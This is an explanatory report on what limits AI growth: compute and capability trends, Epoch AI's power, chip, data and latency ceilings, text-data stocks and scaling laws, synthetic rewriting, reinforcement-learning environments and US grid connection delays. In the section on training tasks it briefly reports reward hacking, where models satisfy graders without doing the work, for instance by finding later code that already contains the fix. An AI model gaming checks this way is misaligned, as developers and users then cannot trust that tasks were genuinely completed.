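# What limits the growth of AI, and what real-world use shows that benchmarks do not

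## The inputs to AI growth, and what it means for one to be the limit

To build artificial intelligence (AI) systems such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, companies need data for the systems to learn from, specialized chips, electricity to run the chips, and money to pay for the rest. Developers have used rapidly growing amounts of computing since about 2010, and the systems have become far more capable. Researchers disagree about how long this growth can continue and which of these inputs will run short first. They also disagree about how to interpret the gap between AI systems' test scores and the benefits people and firms get from using them.

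### Three things that grow

"AI growth" can mean growth in the computing power that developers use, in the capability that tests measure, or in how much people and firms use AI. These grow at different rates, and people often mistake evidence about one for evidence about another.

A language model is a very large mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, its parameters. During training the model reads text as tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word, and predicts each next token, while a training program adjusts the parameters to improve the predictions. "Training compute" means the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that this takes. A standard approximation is:

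training compute = 6 × parameters × training tokens

Running the finished model to answer requests, called inference, takes more computing on the same kinds of chip. Chips differ in speed, so analysts often state computing capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would supply the same capacity.

The nonprofit research institute Epoch AI keeps a public record of these quantities. Its dashboard *Trends in AI* (November 2026) estimates that the training compute of leading language models has grown about 5 times a year since 2020 (90% interval 4 to 6 times), doubling every 5.2 months. Developers achieved this by running more chips at once, training for longer and buying better chips, and the cost of training rose about 3.5 times a year. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) notes that data on closed models, whose developers keep the details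 private, is limited after early 2025. The fivefold figure is therefore more reliable for 2020 to 2024 than for the last two years.

Capability needs a different yardstick. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years: the best models all score near the top, and the test can no longer tell them apart. The institute therefore combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. As Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes, a statistical model borrowed from educational testing estimates a capability for every AI model and a difficulty and slope for every benchmark, all at once, from the scores alone:

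expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

The institute then adjusts the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150.

On this scale the best models have gained 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI found that models not trained to reason this way gained 6 points a year. The 14-point trend has held so far. Epoch AI fitted it to record-setting models up to June 2026, and extending it to mid-September gives a score of just under 166. In *Data Insights*, Epoch AI scored GPT-6 Astra, the leading model that month, at 166.

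It is harder to say what a point on the index is worth. Epoch AI calls absolute values meaningless by themselves but offers a rough conversion. When the index launched, a 5-point gain corresponded to a doubling of the time horizon, the length of task (in skilled human working time) at which an AI system succeeds half the time. If that still holds, 14 points a year means a doubling about every four months. The index also shares the faults of the benchmarks it combines, since developers can tune models to well-known ones. A single number also hides specialization. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the index, found that Claude models did better than their overall capability predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that no single number cleanly captures capability. They chose one mainly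 for simplicity, and defend the choice by noting that the results agree with experts' assessments of the models and with earlier estimates of how fast training methods have become more efficient.

Computing and capability can grow at different rates. In late 2024 the index began rising more than twice as fast, while training compute, as far as is known, kept growing at its earlier rate. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found the same acceleration in three of the four measures it examined and linked it to reasoning models, a better method that raised capability as larger inputs had before.

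Economic use also grows at a different rate from benchmark scores. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, raised its annualized revenue (recent revenue projected over a full year) from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Over roughly the same months, the highest score on the index rose from 155 to just under 159. High scores do not guarantee usefulness in a given office, either. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 trial that tested six models on the institute's own work tasks. None of them, including the two index leaders, met the institute's standard for an employee.

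### Why the scarcest input decides

AI computation requires both chips and electricity. Economists call inputs that are used together complements. When complements must be used in fixed proportions, the one in shortest supply relative to need limits output, and adding more of the others doesn't help. Suppose a developer has enough power for a training run of 100 units and enough chips for one of 500. Doubling the power would double the size of the possible run, but doubling the chips would not change it. Power is then the binding constraint, meaning the input whose shortage currently limits growth.

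Data can also be the limit, though the need for it grows more slowly than computing. Under a common rule of thumb called Chinchilla scaling, developers get the most from their computing when they train on about 20 tokens per parameter. By the formula above, training compute is then 0.3 times the square of the number of tokens, so 30 times more text supports 900 times more computing. A developer who has run out of text gets less and less from extra chips.

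In practice, developers can vary the proportions of the inputs. A developer short of chips can train for longer, one short of power at a single site can spread a training run over several sites, and one short of text can use computing power to generate more. Each substitute has drawbacks, and most take time to arrange.

### Epoch AI's four ceilings

The fullest attempt to apply this logic, Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (August 2024), is now more than two years old. It tested whether training compute could keep growing at about 4 times a year, Epoch's estimate of the trend at that time, until the end of the decade. Epoch estimated four ceilings separately, the lowest of which sets the limit. For each one, it projected the supply available in 2030, estimated the share a single developer could obtain, and converted that share into the largest possible training run, assuming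 runs of two to nine months.

The ranges below are 80% confidence intervals. The notation 2e29 means a 2 followed by 29 zeros. Training GPT-4, the leading model of 2023, took roughly 2e25 FLOP.

| Constraint | Supply assumed for one training run in 2030 | Largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 2 to 45 gigawatts, spread over several US sites | 2e28 to 2e30 |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents | 1e29 to 5e30 |
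| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens, counting images and video | 6e28 to 2e32 |
| Latency | Minimum time for each sequential step of training | 3e30 to 1e32 |

Epoch AI estimated that the US electricity supply could support a training run of 2e29 FLOP by 2030, but only by a thin margin. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, one of the largest models of 2024, on 16,000 H100 chips drawing 27 megawatts. A run of 2e29 FLOP would be 5,000 times larger. Epoch AI expected chips to become 4 times more energy-efficient by 2030, a shorter number format to double efficiency again, and training to last 3 times as long. With these changes, the run would need only about 200 times as much power as Llama's, or some 6 gigawatts. US data center capacity might grow from 40 to 90 gigawatts, of which other uses would take about 60. That leaves 30 for AI, and the best-placed company might use 26% of it, about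 8 gigawatts, for one run.

Chip supply was a looser limit. The same run would need almost 20 million H100-equivalents, and the central projection was that about 100 million would be available for it after dividing production among rival developers and setting some aside for inference.

Latency limits how large a training run can be. Training proceeds in batches, and each batch must finish before the next can start, because the parameters change in between. Within a batch, the calculation passes through the model's layers one after another, and signals between chips take a minimum time at every layer. Larger models have more layers and need more batches, so at some size a run cannot finish within nine months, however many chips it has. This limit was far higher than the others.

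The institute concluded that training runs of about 2e29 FLOP would likely be feasible by 2030. Such a run would use 10,000 times as much compute as GPT-4, the same ratio as between GPT-4 and GPT-2, which was released in 2019. Power would probably be the first limit and chips the second. The 2e29 figure is a central estimate, and the table's low estimates for power, chips and data all fall below it. Data is the least certain of the four limits, with a range of more than three orders of magnitude. Text from the indexed web alone would have supported only about 8e28 FLOP, so the conclusion depends on images and video, whose value for training a reasoning system nobody had established. The institute also left open whether anyone would pay for a cluster costing hundreds of billions of dollars.

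### Ceiling, delay or price

An input can limit growth through a hard ceiling, a delay or a rising price, and hardly any of these limits are hard ceilings. A hard ceiling is a quantity that no spending can raise within the period in question. With a delay, spending raises the quantity, but only after a wait. With a rising price, more is available now to anyone who pays the higher price. The differences matter for forecasts because a ceiling stops growth, a delay slows it, and a higher price mostly determines who can grow.

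Latency is the closest to a hard limit, because signals can't travel faster than light, but even that limit would shift with a different network layout or larger batches. Electricity is mainly a source of delay. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that gas and solar plants take under two years to build, but that new plants waited about five years to connect to the US grid and transmission lines took about ten. It capped its power estimate at what utilities and analysts were already forecasting, and judged that a developer planning three to five years ahead could get much more. The price of power was a smaller concern, since building and running gas plants for the chips would add about 20% to the cost of the hardware, and perhaps 40% by 2030. A shortage of data may also become an added expense. Epoch AI guessed that if models can write good training material for their successors, computing costs would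 roughly double, though no one had shown this working at the scale of a leading model.

Training time is a less obvious example. Longer runs have supplied about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, but Epoch AI argues that runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile. It expects leading developers to reach that length around 2027. Training compute would then grow more slowly unless they added chips faster.

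### From the largest run to the whole supply

Growth is roughly in line with the 2024 study. The largest training run that Epoch AI lists is Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, at about 5e26 FLOP. A run of 2e29 FLOP would be 400 times larger, and fivefold annual growth would reach that size in under four years.

However, the size of the largest training run has become a poorer guide to the field. The study assumed that a developer would put about 80% of its computing into training, but Epoch AI has since estimated that the power AI uses divides about equally among training, experiments and inference. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that companies now spend heavily on experiments to find better training methods before they commit to a long run, and that evaluators did not find Grok 4 markedly better than smaller rivals. *Today's largest data center can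 do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) calculates that one Microsoft site could complete 23 runs the size of GPT-4's every month, so developers had the capacity for big runs but chose to use their chips in other ways. A shortage of computing now would limit experiments and the handling of customers' requests as much as any single giant model.

That makes the total supply of computing more important, because it grows more slowly than the leading companies' demand. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. OpenAI's own capacity grew about 4 times a year through 2025, which was possible only because it took a larger share of the world's chips. In an illustration from Epoch AI, two companies that start with 20% of the world's AI computing and grow a third faster than the world total would hold about 80% within five years. After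 that, they could grow only as fast as the supply. To keep growing fourfold a year, they would need worldwide spending on AI chips and data centers to more than double every year, from a base near $1 trillion.

Analysts disagree about how bad a slowdown would be. Epoch AI sees no reason to expect a sudden halt, because even flat spending would keep adding chips for years, and the chips would keep improving. A more pessimistic essay, *Slowdown After 2028*, argues that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029, just as natural text runs out, so an advance like that of the roughly six years since ChatGPT could take another 20 to 25 years. Much depends on whether reasoning training creates new abilities or mostly draws out what a model has already learned, a question the essay leaves open. *AI in 2030*, Epoch AI's 2025 sequel to its scaling study, projects that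 the trends will last the decade. It lists investors changing their minds among the more plausible ways the trends could break, along with tight regulation and shortages of chips or energy.

Each kind of shortage would have different signs. If developers lacked electricity, finished chips would sit in storage waiting for a power connection. If they lacked data, training compute would keep growing but capability scores would stop improving. If they lacked money, chip rental prices would fall and orders would be cancelled, probably because users didn't find AI useful enough to keep paying for it. In the first months of 2026, however, the hourly price of renting an AI chip rose about 30%, and Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for computing in xAI's data centers. Anthropic had money to spend but not enough chips installed and running. The deal doesn't show whether chips or electricity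 was scarcer, or whether Anthropic's customers gain enough from the service to justify the rent. Which input limits AI growth now, and if that changed, how would the way people use AI, pay for it and profit from it change?

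## Training data: how much text exists and how far it can be stretched

Companies can order more chips and build more power plants, but most of the text that language models learn from already exists, and people add to it slowly. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Pre-training under infinite compute* that web text grows by about 3% a year. The computing power used for pre-training, the first stage in which a model learns to predict text, has grown about fourfold a year. If both rates hold, developers will eventually have too little text to make use of all their computing power.

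### Counting the text

In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated the usable stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They started from Google's index, which they took to cover about 250 billion web pages. The average page in Common Crawl, a free public archive of the web, holds about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes about four bytes. Multiplying these figures, with the uncertainty in each, gave a raw stock of 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% interval of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. The interval is wide mainly because nobody outside Google knows how many pages the index covers.

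Villalobos and colleagues then adjusted their estimate for quality and repetition. Much web text is too poor to help a model, and filtering experiments by other groups suggested keeping only 10% to 40% of it after removing duplicates. The researchers multiplied the remainder by 3 to 5, because a model can keep improving when trained on the same text several times. The 300 trillion tokens therefore include roughly 100 trillion tokens of distinct, good text, and the rest is an allowance for repetition.

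The estimate leaves out private text. Closed social platforms and messaging apps each hold roughly a quadrillion tokens, but using them would violate users' privacy, and the data is split among rival companies. Even all of it would last developers only about another year and a half. Paying people to write more would not help much either. Ten million people typing all day could produce 70 trillion words a year, for hundreds of billions of dollars in wages.

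### How much text a training run needs

The usual way to work out how much text a run needs comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained over 400 models, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and recorded each one's loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. They then fitted a formula:

loss = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

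N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants fitted to the results. E is the loss that no model can avoid, because the next word in a text is never fully predictable. The second term is the loss from the model's limited size, which shrinks as N grows. The third is the loss from limited training text, which shrinks as D grows.

Since training compute is about 6 × N × D, a developer with a fixed compute budget must trade parameters (N) against training tokens (D). Three analyses of the runs all indicated that the two should grow at about the same rate. To test this, the team trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. An earlier model, Gopher, had used the same amount of compute with four times as many parameters and about a fifth of the text. Chinchilla beat it on a wide range of tests. The approximate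 rule of 20 tokens per parameter comes from Chinchilla's ratio. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt based on a partial reconstruction of the data, disputed the precision of the fitted constants.

Under the rule, compute is 0.3 × D², so a run needs √(compute / 0.3) tokens.

| Training run | Compute (FLOP) | Tokens needed | Parameters | Share of the 300 trillion stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
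| Grok 4's size, the largest run Epoch AI lists | 5e26 | 41 trillion | 2 trillion | 14% |
| A run that uses the whole stock | 2.7e28 | 300 trillion | 15 trillion | 100% |
| The run Epoch AI judged feasible by 2030 | 2e29 | 820 trillion | 41 trillion | about 270% |

The rule implies these amounts, but xAI may have trained Grok 4 on more or less text. Because the text needed grows with the square root of computing, computing can grow 54-fold from Grok 4's level before the stock of text runs out. At the past rate of fivefold a year, that takes about two and a half years from Grok 4's release in July 2025. The 2030 run is well past that point, so Epoch AI had to count images and video as training data in its study of the four ceilings.

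### Where the forecast stands

Villalobos and colleagues combined two projections of demand. One extrapolated the growth in dataset sizes since 2010, which was about 2.4 times a year. The other converted expected growth in computing to tokens with the formula above. Together they gave 2028 as the median year in which a single training run would use the full stock, with an 80% interval of 2026 to 2032.

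In 2022, the same team predicted that developers would use up high-quality text by 2024. That forecast failed because it defined usable text too narrowly. The team had assumed that about half of any good dataset had to come from curated sources such as books and scientific papers, which put the stock at only about 10 trillion tokens. Other researchers then found that carefully filtered web pages work at least as well, and that models can be trained on the same text more than once with little loss. The new forecast depends just as heavily on what counts as usable.

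The 2026 to 2032 window has begun, but published dataset sizes are still far below the stock. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens in 2024, and Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* (2025) gives 15.5 trillion for a leading Chinese model. DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, trained its V4 models on more than 32 trillion tokens in 2026, about a tenth of the stock. If datasets had grown 2.4 times a year from Llama 3, they would have reached about 86 trillion tokens by 2026, but the largest published figure has grown only about 1.5 times a year. Starting from DeepSeek's level, the stock would run out around the end of 2028 at the faster rate and around 2032 at the slower one. However, the published figures are incomplete. OpenAI and Google did not publish token counts for GPT-4 or Gemini Ultra, and the largest closed models since then may have used much more text than DeepSeek.

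The web is also becoming a worse source of human writing, because growth in the number of pages no longer means equal growth in text written by people. According to The Decoder, DeepSeek filtered batches of automatically generated and templated pages out of its web data.

### Why cheap models use more text

The rule of 20 tokens per parameter does not account for the compute needed to run a model after training. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that developers train small models on far more text than the rule suggests because small models take less compute to run. Researchers call this overtraining. A model overtrained by a factor of 5 is trained on 100 tokens per parameter, and it needs √5, or about 2.2, times as much text as a model that follows the rule and uses the same training compute.

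DeepSeek's larger V4 model is an extreme case. It has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only 49 billion of them for any one token, and it was trained on about 33 trillion tokens, or about 670 per active parameter. By the standard approximation, training took about 1e25 FLOP, a fiftieth of Grok 4's total. Under the Chinchilla rule, the best number of tokens for that much compute is less than 6 trillion. At DeepSeek's ratio, a training run with as much compute as Grok 4's would need about 240 trillion tokens, most of the estimated stock. The comparison is rough because Hoffmann and colleagues fitted their rule to models that use every parameter for every token.

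Villalobos and colleagues calculated that developers would use up the stock of text by 2027 if they overtrained their largest models by a factor of 5, and by 2025 if by a factor of 100. Overtraining the largest models by a factor of 100 was always unlikely, since it is very expensive at that size.

A developer short of text can also keep enlarging the model while the dataset stays the same size. This shrinks the model-size term in the loss formula but not the dataset-size term, so progress eventually stops. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that this approach could yield gains equivalent to up to 100 times more computing before reaching a plateau. The resulting models would be expensive to run.

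### Reading the same text again

The allowance for rereading comes from experiments by Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, who trained about 400 models of up to 9 billion parameters. In one comparison, a model read 44 billion tokens four times, while another of the same size read 178 billion different tokens once. The model that reread its text finished with a loss only 0.5% higher. The team summarized its results in a formula for what repeated text is worth:

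effective tokens = U × [1 + 15 × (1 − e^(−R/15))]

Training on the same text four times is worth about as much as training once on 3.7 times as much new text. Sixteen passes are worth about 10.5 times as much, and no number of passes can be worth more than 16 times as much. Computer code could also stand in for about half of the text, even when the models were tested on ordinary language.

In this formula, extra passes can stop helping but can never do harm. But some of the models did get worse with too many passes, and the team left most of those runs out when it fitted the curve. Kim and colleagues studied that failure using only 200 million tokens of web text and assuming unlimited computing. With standard settings, loss fell for the first several passes and then rose, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. This is overfitting, in which a model learns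 accidental features of its training text that do not carry over to new text.

Their main remedy was much stronger weight decay, a setting that pulls parameters towards zero during training and so discourages memorizing. The best value for the largest models was about 30 times the usual one. With it, loss fell steadily as models grew, towards an estimated floor of 3.43. Averaging the predictions of several separately trained models (an ensemble) lowered the estimated floor to 3.27. Combining ensembles with larger models did as well as the standard method would with 5.17 times more text. Running eight models for every request takes a lot of computation, so the team trained one small model to imitate an ensemble of eight, which kept 83% of the benefit.

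Those experiments used less than a millionth of the estimated text stock. The team's projections suggest that the savings persist with more data, but no one has published a test near the size of a leading model. Other techniques add smaller gains. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) also trained the model to predict text with random words hidden. On top of strong weight decay, this improved the model about as much as having 1.3 times as much distinct text would.

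Newer formulas include the harm from repetition. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, trained hundreds of models of up to 1 billion parameters, with up to 16 passes over the text. They kept the Chinchilla formula, counted repeated tokens as if they were fresh, and added a penalty. In its simplest form the penalty is:

P × R × N / U

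P is a fitted constant. The penalty grows with the number of repeats and the size of the model, and shrinks as distinct text increases. Beyond some point, a developer should therefore spend extra computing on a larger model and make fewer passes than under the older formula. Lovelace and colleagues tested this by using each formula to choose a model for the same text and computing budget, then training both. With 500 million distinct tokens, the older formula gave 950 million parameters and seven passes, while theirs gave 2.2 billion parameters and three passes, and the larger model predicted new text better. Strong weight decay cut the penalty by about 70%, which helps explain why Kim and colleagues needed so much of it.

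Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, measured the value of a repeated token in models of 14 million to 600 million parameters and found that it falls as models grow. Extending their curve, they would recommend four passes over the data only for models of about 3 billion parameters, and fewer for larger ones. If that holds for models with trillions of parameters, the 300 trillion estimate allows for too much rereading, and the effective stock is closer to 100 trillion tokens. By the worked example, that would support a run of only about 3e27 FLOP, six times the size of Grok 4's. But this is a very long extrapolation from models thousands of times smaller.

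Scarce, especially valuable text can be stretched further when it is mixed with plentiful general text. In *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026), Apple researchers Sedova, Seto and colleagues ran more than 2,000 training runs that combined the two, using a small amount of target text such as German or mathematics. The target text could be repeated 15 to 20 times before it stopped helping, because the general text kept supplying something new. The team also compared strict and loose quality filters. In long runs, training on roughly the best tenth of web documents worked better than repeating the best hundredth. A developer short of excellent text may therefore do better to include some that is merely good.

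### Text that models write

Models can also produce text in almost any quantity. By early 2024, OpenAI's models were reportedly generating about 100 billion words a day. The objection to training on such text is that it can cause model collapse. A model's output contains too much of what is common and too little of what is rare. A successor trained on that output loses more of the rare material, and after several rounds the text becomes uniform and unrealistic. In 2024, Villalobos and colleagues judged the evidence on training with model-written text to be mixed, and noted that keeping human text in the training data reduces the damage.

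Developers now commonly have a model rewrite human documents rather than write new ones from scratch. Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, studied how much rewriting is worthwhile. They used a small model to turn web pages into tutorials, tables, lists of questions and answers, or mathematical explanations. They then trained new models on mixtures containing from 0% to 100% rewritten text, and included the computing used for rewriting in the total.

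In the first set of experiments, human text was plentiful. The share of rewrites in the training data that gave the best predictions of general web text rose with the training budget, from under 10% at 3e18 FLOP to 32% at 1e22. From the results of small runs, the team forecast the loss of a 22-billion-parameter model to within 1.1%. On 10 of 16 sources, that model predicted text better than the model that had written its rewrites, after about a tenth as much training compute. So a rewriter's ability does not set a firm upper limit on what a model can gain from its rewrites.

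The second set is closer to the problem that leading developers face. The researchers used only 5 billion tokens of human text. For each new model, they first trained a rewriter of the same size on that text, then used a small set of examples from a stronger model to teach it to follow instructions. Models trained only on the human text began to overfit after about three passes. Adding rewrites gave better results than the best run on human text alone at every size tested, up to 3 billion parameters. With the largest computing budget, the best mixture for the 3-billion-parameter model was 71% rewrites. The team's formula estimates that such a mixture takes about one and a half times as much computing as training on the same number of human tokens. That is somewhat less than the doubling Epoch AI had guessed for model-written training material.

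This result is good evidence against the simplest version of the collapse argument, since a model improved by training on text written by another model no larger than itself. But every rewrite in the study started from a human-written document, and the study included only one round of rewriting, so it did not test what happens when each generation of models rewrites the output of the last.

Researchers also disagree about whether rewriting still helps large models. Qin and colleagues projected from their small models that paraphrased text becomes ineffective at about 7 billion parameters. Roberts and colleagues dispute this because their 22-billion-parameter model predicted text clearly better than an equal training run on human text alone. That result is weaker evidence than it seems, because the rewriter had trained on specialized code and mathematics that were scarce in the human text.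 The largest gain was on computer code, and the rewrites made almost no difference on two collections of ordinary web pages. A fairer test would use a rewriter without this advantage, but the largest model tested that way had 3 billion parameters.

### From text to tasks

After pre-training, developers increasingly rely on reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, an automatic grader scores each attempt, and a training program adjusts the parameters to make successful approaches more likely. Because the model's own attempts serve as training material, developers need less new text, but they do need tasks of the right difficulty and graders they can trust.

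A task usually runs inside a practice environment, a simulated workplace where the model can act. In one example from Barber and Denain, who questioned 18 people in the industry for an Epoch AI newsletter in early 2026, the model must find the cheapest two-bedroom listing for certain dates on a copy of a travel site. In another, it must fix a known bug in a software project so that the tests pass.

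Unlike text, tasks can stop being useful for training as models improve. If a model's attempts at a task all fail or all succeed, the scores don't show which approach is better. Several interviewees wanted a model to succeed at least 2% to 3% of the time at the start, and one suggested dropping a task once the success rate reaches about 70%. Each improvement in the models therefore makes some existing tasks useless and creates demand for harder ones.

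A young industry sells these environments. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers AI and chips, counted more than 35 companies in it and reported that OpenAI had bought hundreds of copied websites at about $20,000 each. Barber and Denain heard of prices around $300,000 for a faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack. Single tasks mostly cost $200 to $2,000, though rare ones reach $20,000. Buyers who want exclusive use pay four to five times as much.

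Estimates of total spending vary. The news site The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments within a year. At the usual prices, $1 billion would buy between 500,000 and 5 million tasks. Wing VC's *RL Environments for Agentic AI*, an investor's analysis, put Anthropic's spending on coding and computer-use environments at tens of millions of dollars a year, and forecast that AI companies' spending would grow three to five times into 2026. Both figures could be right, since the first describes a plan and the second covers only two kinds of environment. By Epoch AI's count, Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on computing for research and development in 2025, so $1 billion for environments would be about a quarter of that.

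In *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, Mechanize argues that developers should pay more per task. It values computing at the price a developer could charge customers for it, about $15 per million tokens of output for Grok 4. On a hard task, a model already wrote about 100,000 tokens per attempt, and that length was growing about fivefold a year. At 500,000 tokens, an attempt costs $7.50, so a few hundred attempts cost over $2,000, all of which is wasted if the task is badly made. Mechanize sells environments and gains if developers accept the argument, but the cost of computing does explain why buyers care more about a task's quality than its price.

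Quality is also the hardest thing to increase. Models find ways to satisfy a grader without doing the work, for example by looking up later versions of a software project that already contain the fix. Developers call this reward hacking, and removing the loopholes takes many rounds of testing. Interviewees told Barber and Denain that finding experts to write tasks is fairly easy, but that managing them, checking their work and making sure they don't hand the job to a language model is harder. Companies with many users have some advantage because their usage logs record the tasks people bring to the models.

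Training data is most plentiful where results are easy to check automatically. A mathematics problem has a known answer, and a program either passes its tests or fails them. SemiAnalysis notes that OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, improved most in such fields. Office work is the next large area, because software can often check a finished spreadsheet or customer record once someone has built the simulated office. Other skills are harder to check automatically. Passing tests doesn't show that a program is well designed or that other engineers can maintain it. The quality of an essay, a legal argument or strategic advice is a matter of judgment, and the results of a business decision may take months to appear. A second model can grade such work against an expert's written criteria, but flaws in the criteria or the grader then limit the training. Where experts can produce good work but software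 can't grade it reliably, developers can train the model to imitate finished examples instead, which again makes the supply of human work the limit.

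## Electricity: generating it and getting it to data centers

Developers can make up for scarce training text with more computing, but computing needs electricity. The largest data centers now draw as much power as a city. In most hours of the year, American power plants could generate more than they do. But it takes years to bring that power to a new site and to guarantee it on the hottest afternoons, when everyone else uses more too.

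### How much electricity AI uses

The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, reported in April 2026 that data centers worldwide used 17% more electricity in 2025 than the year before, and that use by AI-focused data centers rose 50%. The agency expects total use to roughly double, from 485 terawatt-hours (TWh, or billion kilowatt-hours) in 2025 to 950 TWh in 2030, and use by AI-focused data centers to triple. The IEA raised its 2030 projection to 1,000 TWh in November 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*.

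Either figure is about 3% of the world's electricity. Down To Earth's *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030* reports that the IEA expects total demand to grow from 28,200 TWh in 2025 to 33,600 TWh in 2030. Data centers would account for about 9% of that increase. They use a larger share of electricity in the United States, where they consumed 176 TWh in 2023, or 4.4% of the national total. eWeek's *AI Data Center Power Demand Is Testing the Grid* cites a government-backed projection that they will use 325 to 580 TWh there by 2028. The high end is nearly twice the low end, which makes it hard for utilities to plan.

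Much of the uncertainty comes from how people will use AI. The IEA estimates that the energy needed for a given AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year. If simple AI text answers replaced every conventional web search, they would use less than 4 TWh a year, under 1% of what data centers use today. But making a video, reasoning at length or running an agent can take hundreds or thousands of times more energy than a simple text answer. Switching from a text question to a request that needs 1,000 times the energy offsets three years of tenfold improvement.

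### Energy, peak power and a connection

Energy is the total a site uses over a period, and power is the rate at which it uses it. A site that draws one gigawatt (GW) all year, roughly the output of a very large power station, uses 8.76 TWh, so 485 TWh a year is an average draw of 55 GW. The world's data centers have a capacity of about 120 GW, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*. The two figures are about a year apart, but they suggest that data centers use around half the power they could draw. The IEA notes that one reason is that operators fill their buildings with servers gradually and often ask for a bigger grid connection than they need at first.

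Electricity supply has to match demand at every moment, so utilities must plan for peak demand, when some types of power plant are more dependable than others. CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, a March 2025 paper from a Washington think tank, applied the ratings of PJM, the largest US grid operator, to the whole country. PJM counts 95% of a nuclear plant's capacity as available at the peak, 84% for coal, 78% for gas, 34% for onshore wind and 13% for solar. Total US generating capacity had grown by 172 GW since 2010, to 1,318 GW, but after this rough adjustment it had not grown at all, because wind and solar had replaced coal.

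A data center also needs lines and transformers that can carry the power to its site. A region can have plenty of power plants and still be unable to serve a new customer if its lines are full. AI makes this harder by concentrating demand. *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), by Epoch AI and the electricity industry's research institute, EPRI, estimated that the largest training runs drew 100 to 150 megawatts (MW) and would exceed 4,000 MW by 2030. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* reports that the power capacity of the largest site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024.

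### Through the connection queue

Suppose a developer wants 500 MW for a new site. Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* (2026) describes a process that is roughly the same on every major US grid. The developer files a request, which costs little, and joins a first-come, first-served queue. When its turn comes, the grid operator adds the site to a computer model of the network at peak demand and looks for lines and transformers that would overload. The operator then identifies the necessary upgrades and quotes the developer a price.

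At this point the developer can withdraw, and many do. A developer that stays receives another quote and a further study of how to connect the site physically. If it accepts, it signs an agreement and the utility starts building the upgrades. The site can't count on its full supply until the upgrades are finished.

Each withdrawal can also delay the projects behind it. For example, if the first developer in line has agreed to pay for a new transformer, the operator may assume the transformer will exist when it studies the next project. If the first developer then drops out, nobody builds the transformer, and the operator may have to repeat the later study. The new study can assign the project much higher upgrade costs. In one extreme case, a restudy raised a 242 MW wind farm's upgrade costs from $33.5 million to $99 million after the farm had begun operating.

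The best statistics on waiting times cover power plants, which go through a separate but similar queue to data centers. For agreements signed in 2023, the median time from request to agreement was 34 months. The median plant that year waited 55 months to connect, compared with less than 20 in 2005. Those delays hold up data centers too, since utilities in a region short of generation can't promise power to new customers until more plants connect. For data centers, CSIS reported waits of up to seven years in Northern Virginia, the world's largest data center market. In the Netherlands, the average wait for a large user can be ten years, according to Latitude Media, and Dublin's grid operator paused new data center agreements until 2028.

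Faster studies would remove only part of the delay. In April 2025 the IEA estimated that a new transmission line takes four to eight years to build in advanced economies, and found that waits for transformers and cables had doubled in three years.

American regulators are trying to speed up the process. In June 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees the interstate grid, ordered grid operators to justify or change their rules for large new users. These are single sites with a peak demand of 50 MW or more, according to National Law Review's *FERC Show Cause Orders on Large Load Interconnection*. PJM responded in November with a plan to study new data centers and new power plants together in 12 months, which it says is twice as fast as the current process. It expects to take the first applications in late November 2027, according to The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files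 Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC*. Even if FERC approves the plan, the first applicants would not have a finished study until around the end of 2028, and would then wait for construction.

### Requests for data centers that nobody will build

The connection queue is a poor guide to how much power data centers will need. In October 2025, developers were asking to connect 143.5 GW of data centers to the main Texas grid, whose record demand from all customers was 85.9 GW. According to Works in Progress, the total is so large because requests are cheap, the wait is long, and developers can't learn the price of connecting until the operator has done its study. Some developers therefore apply in several places for the same project, hoping one will prove suitable, and others apply before they have any customers. These requests lengthen the queue, which gives everyone more reason to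 apply early.

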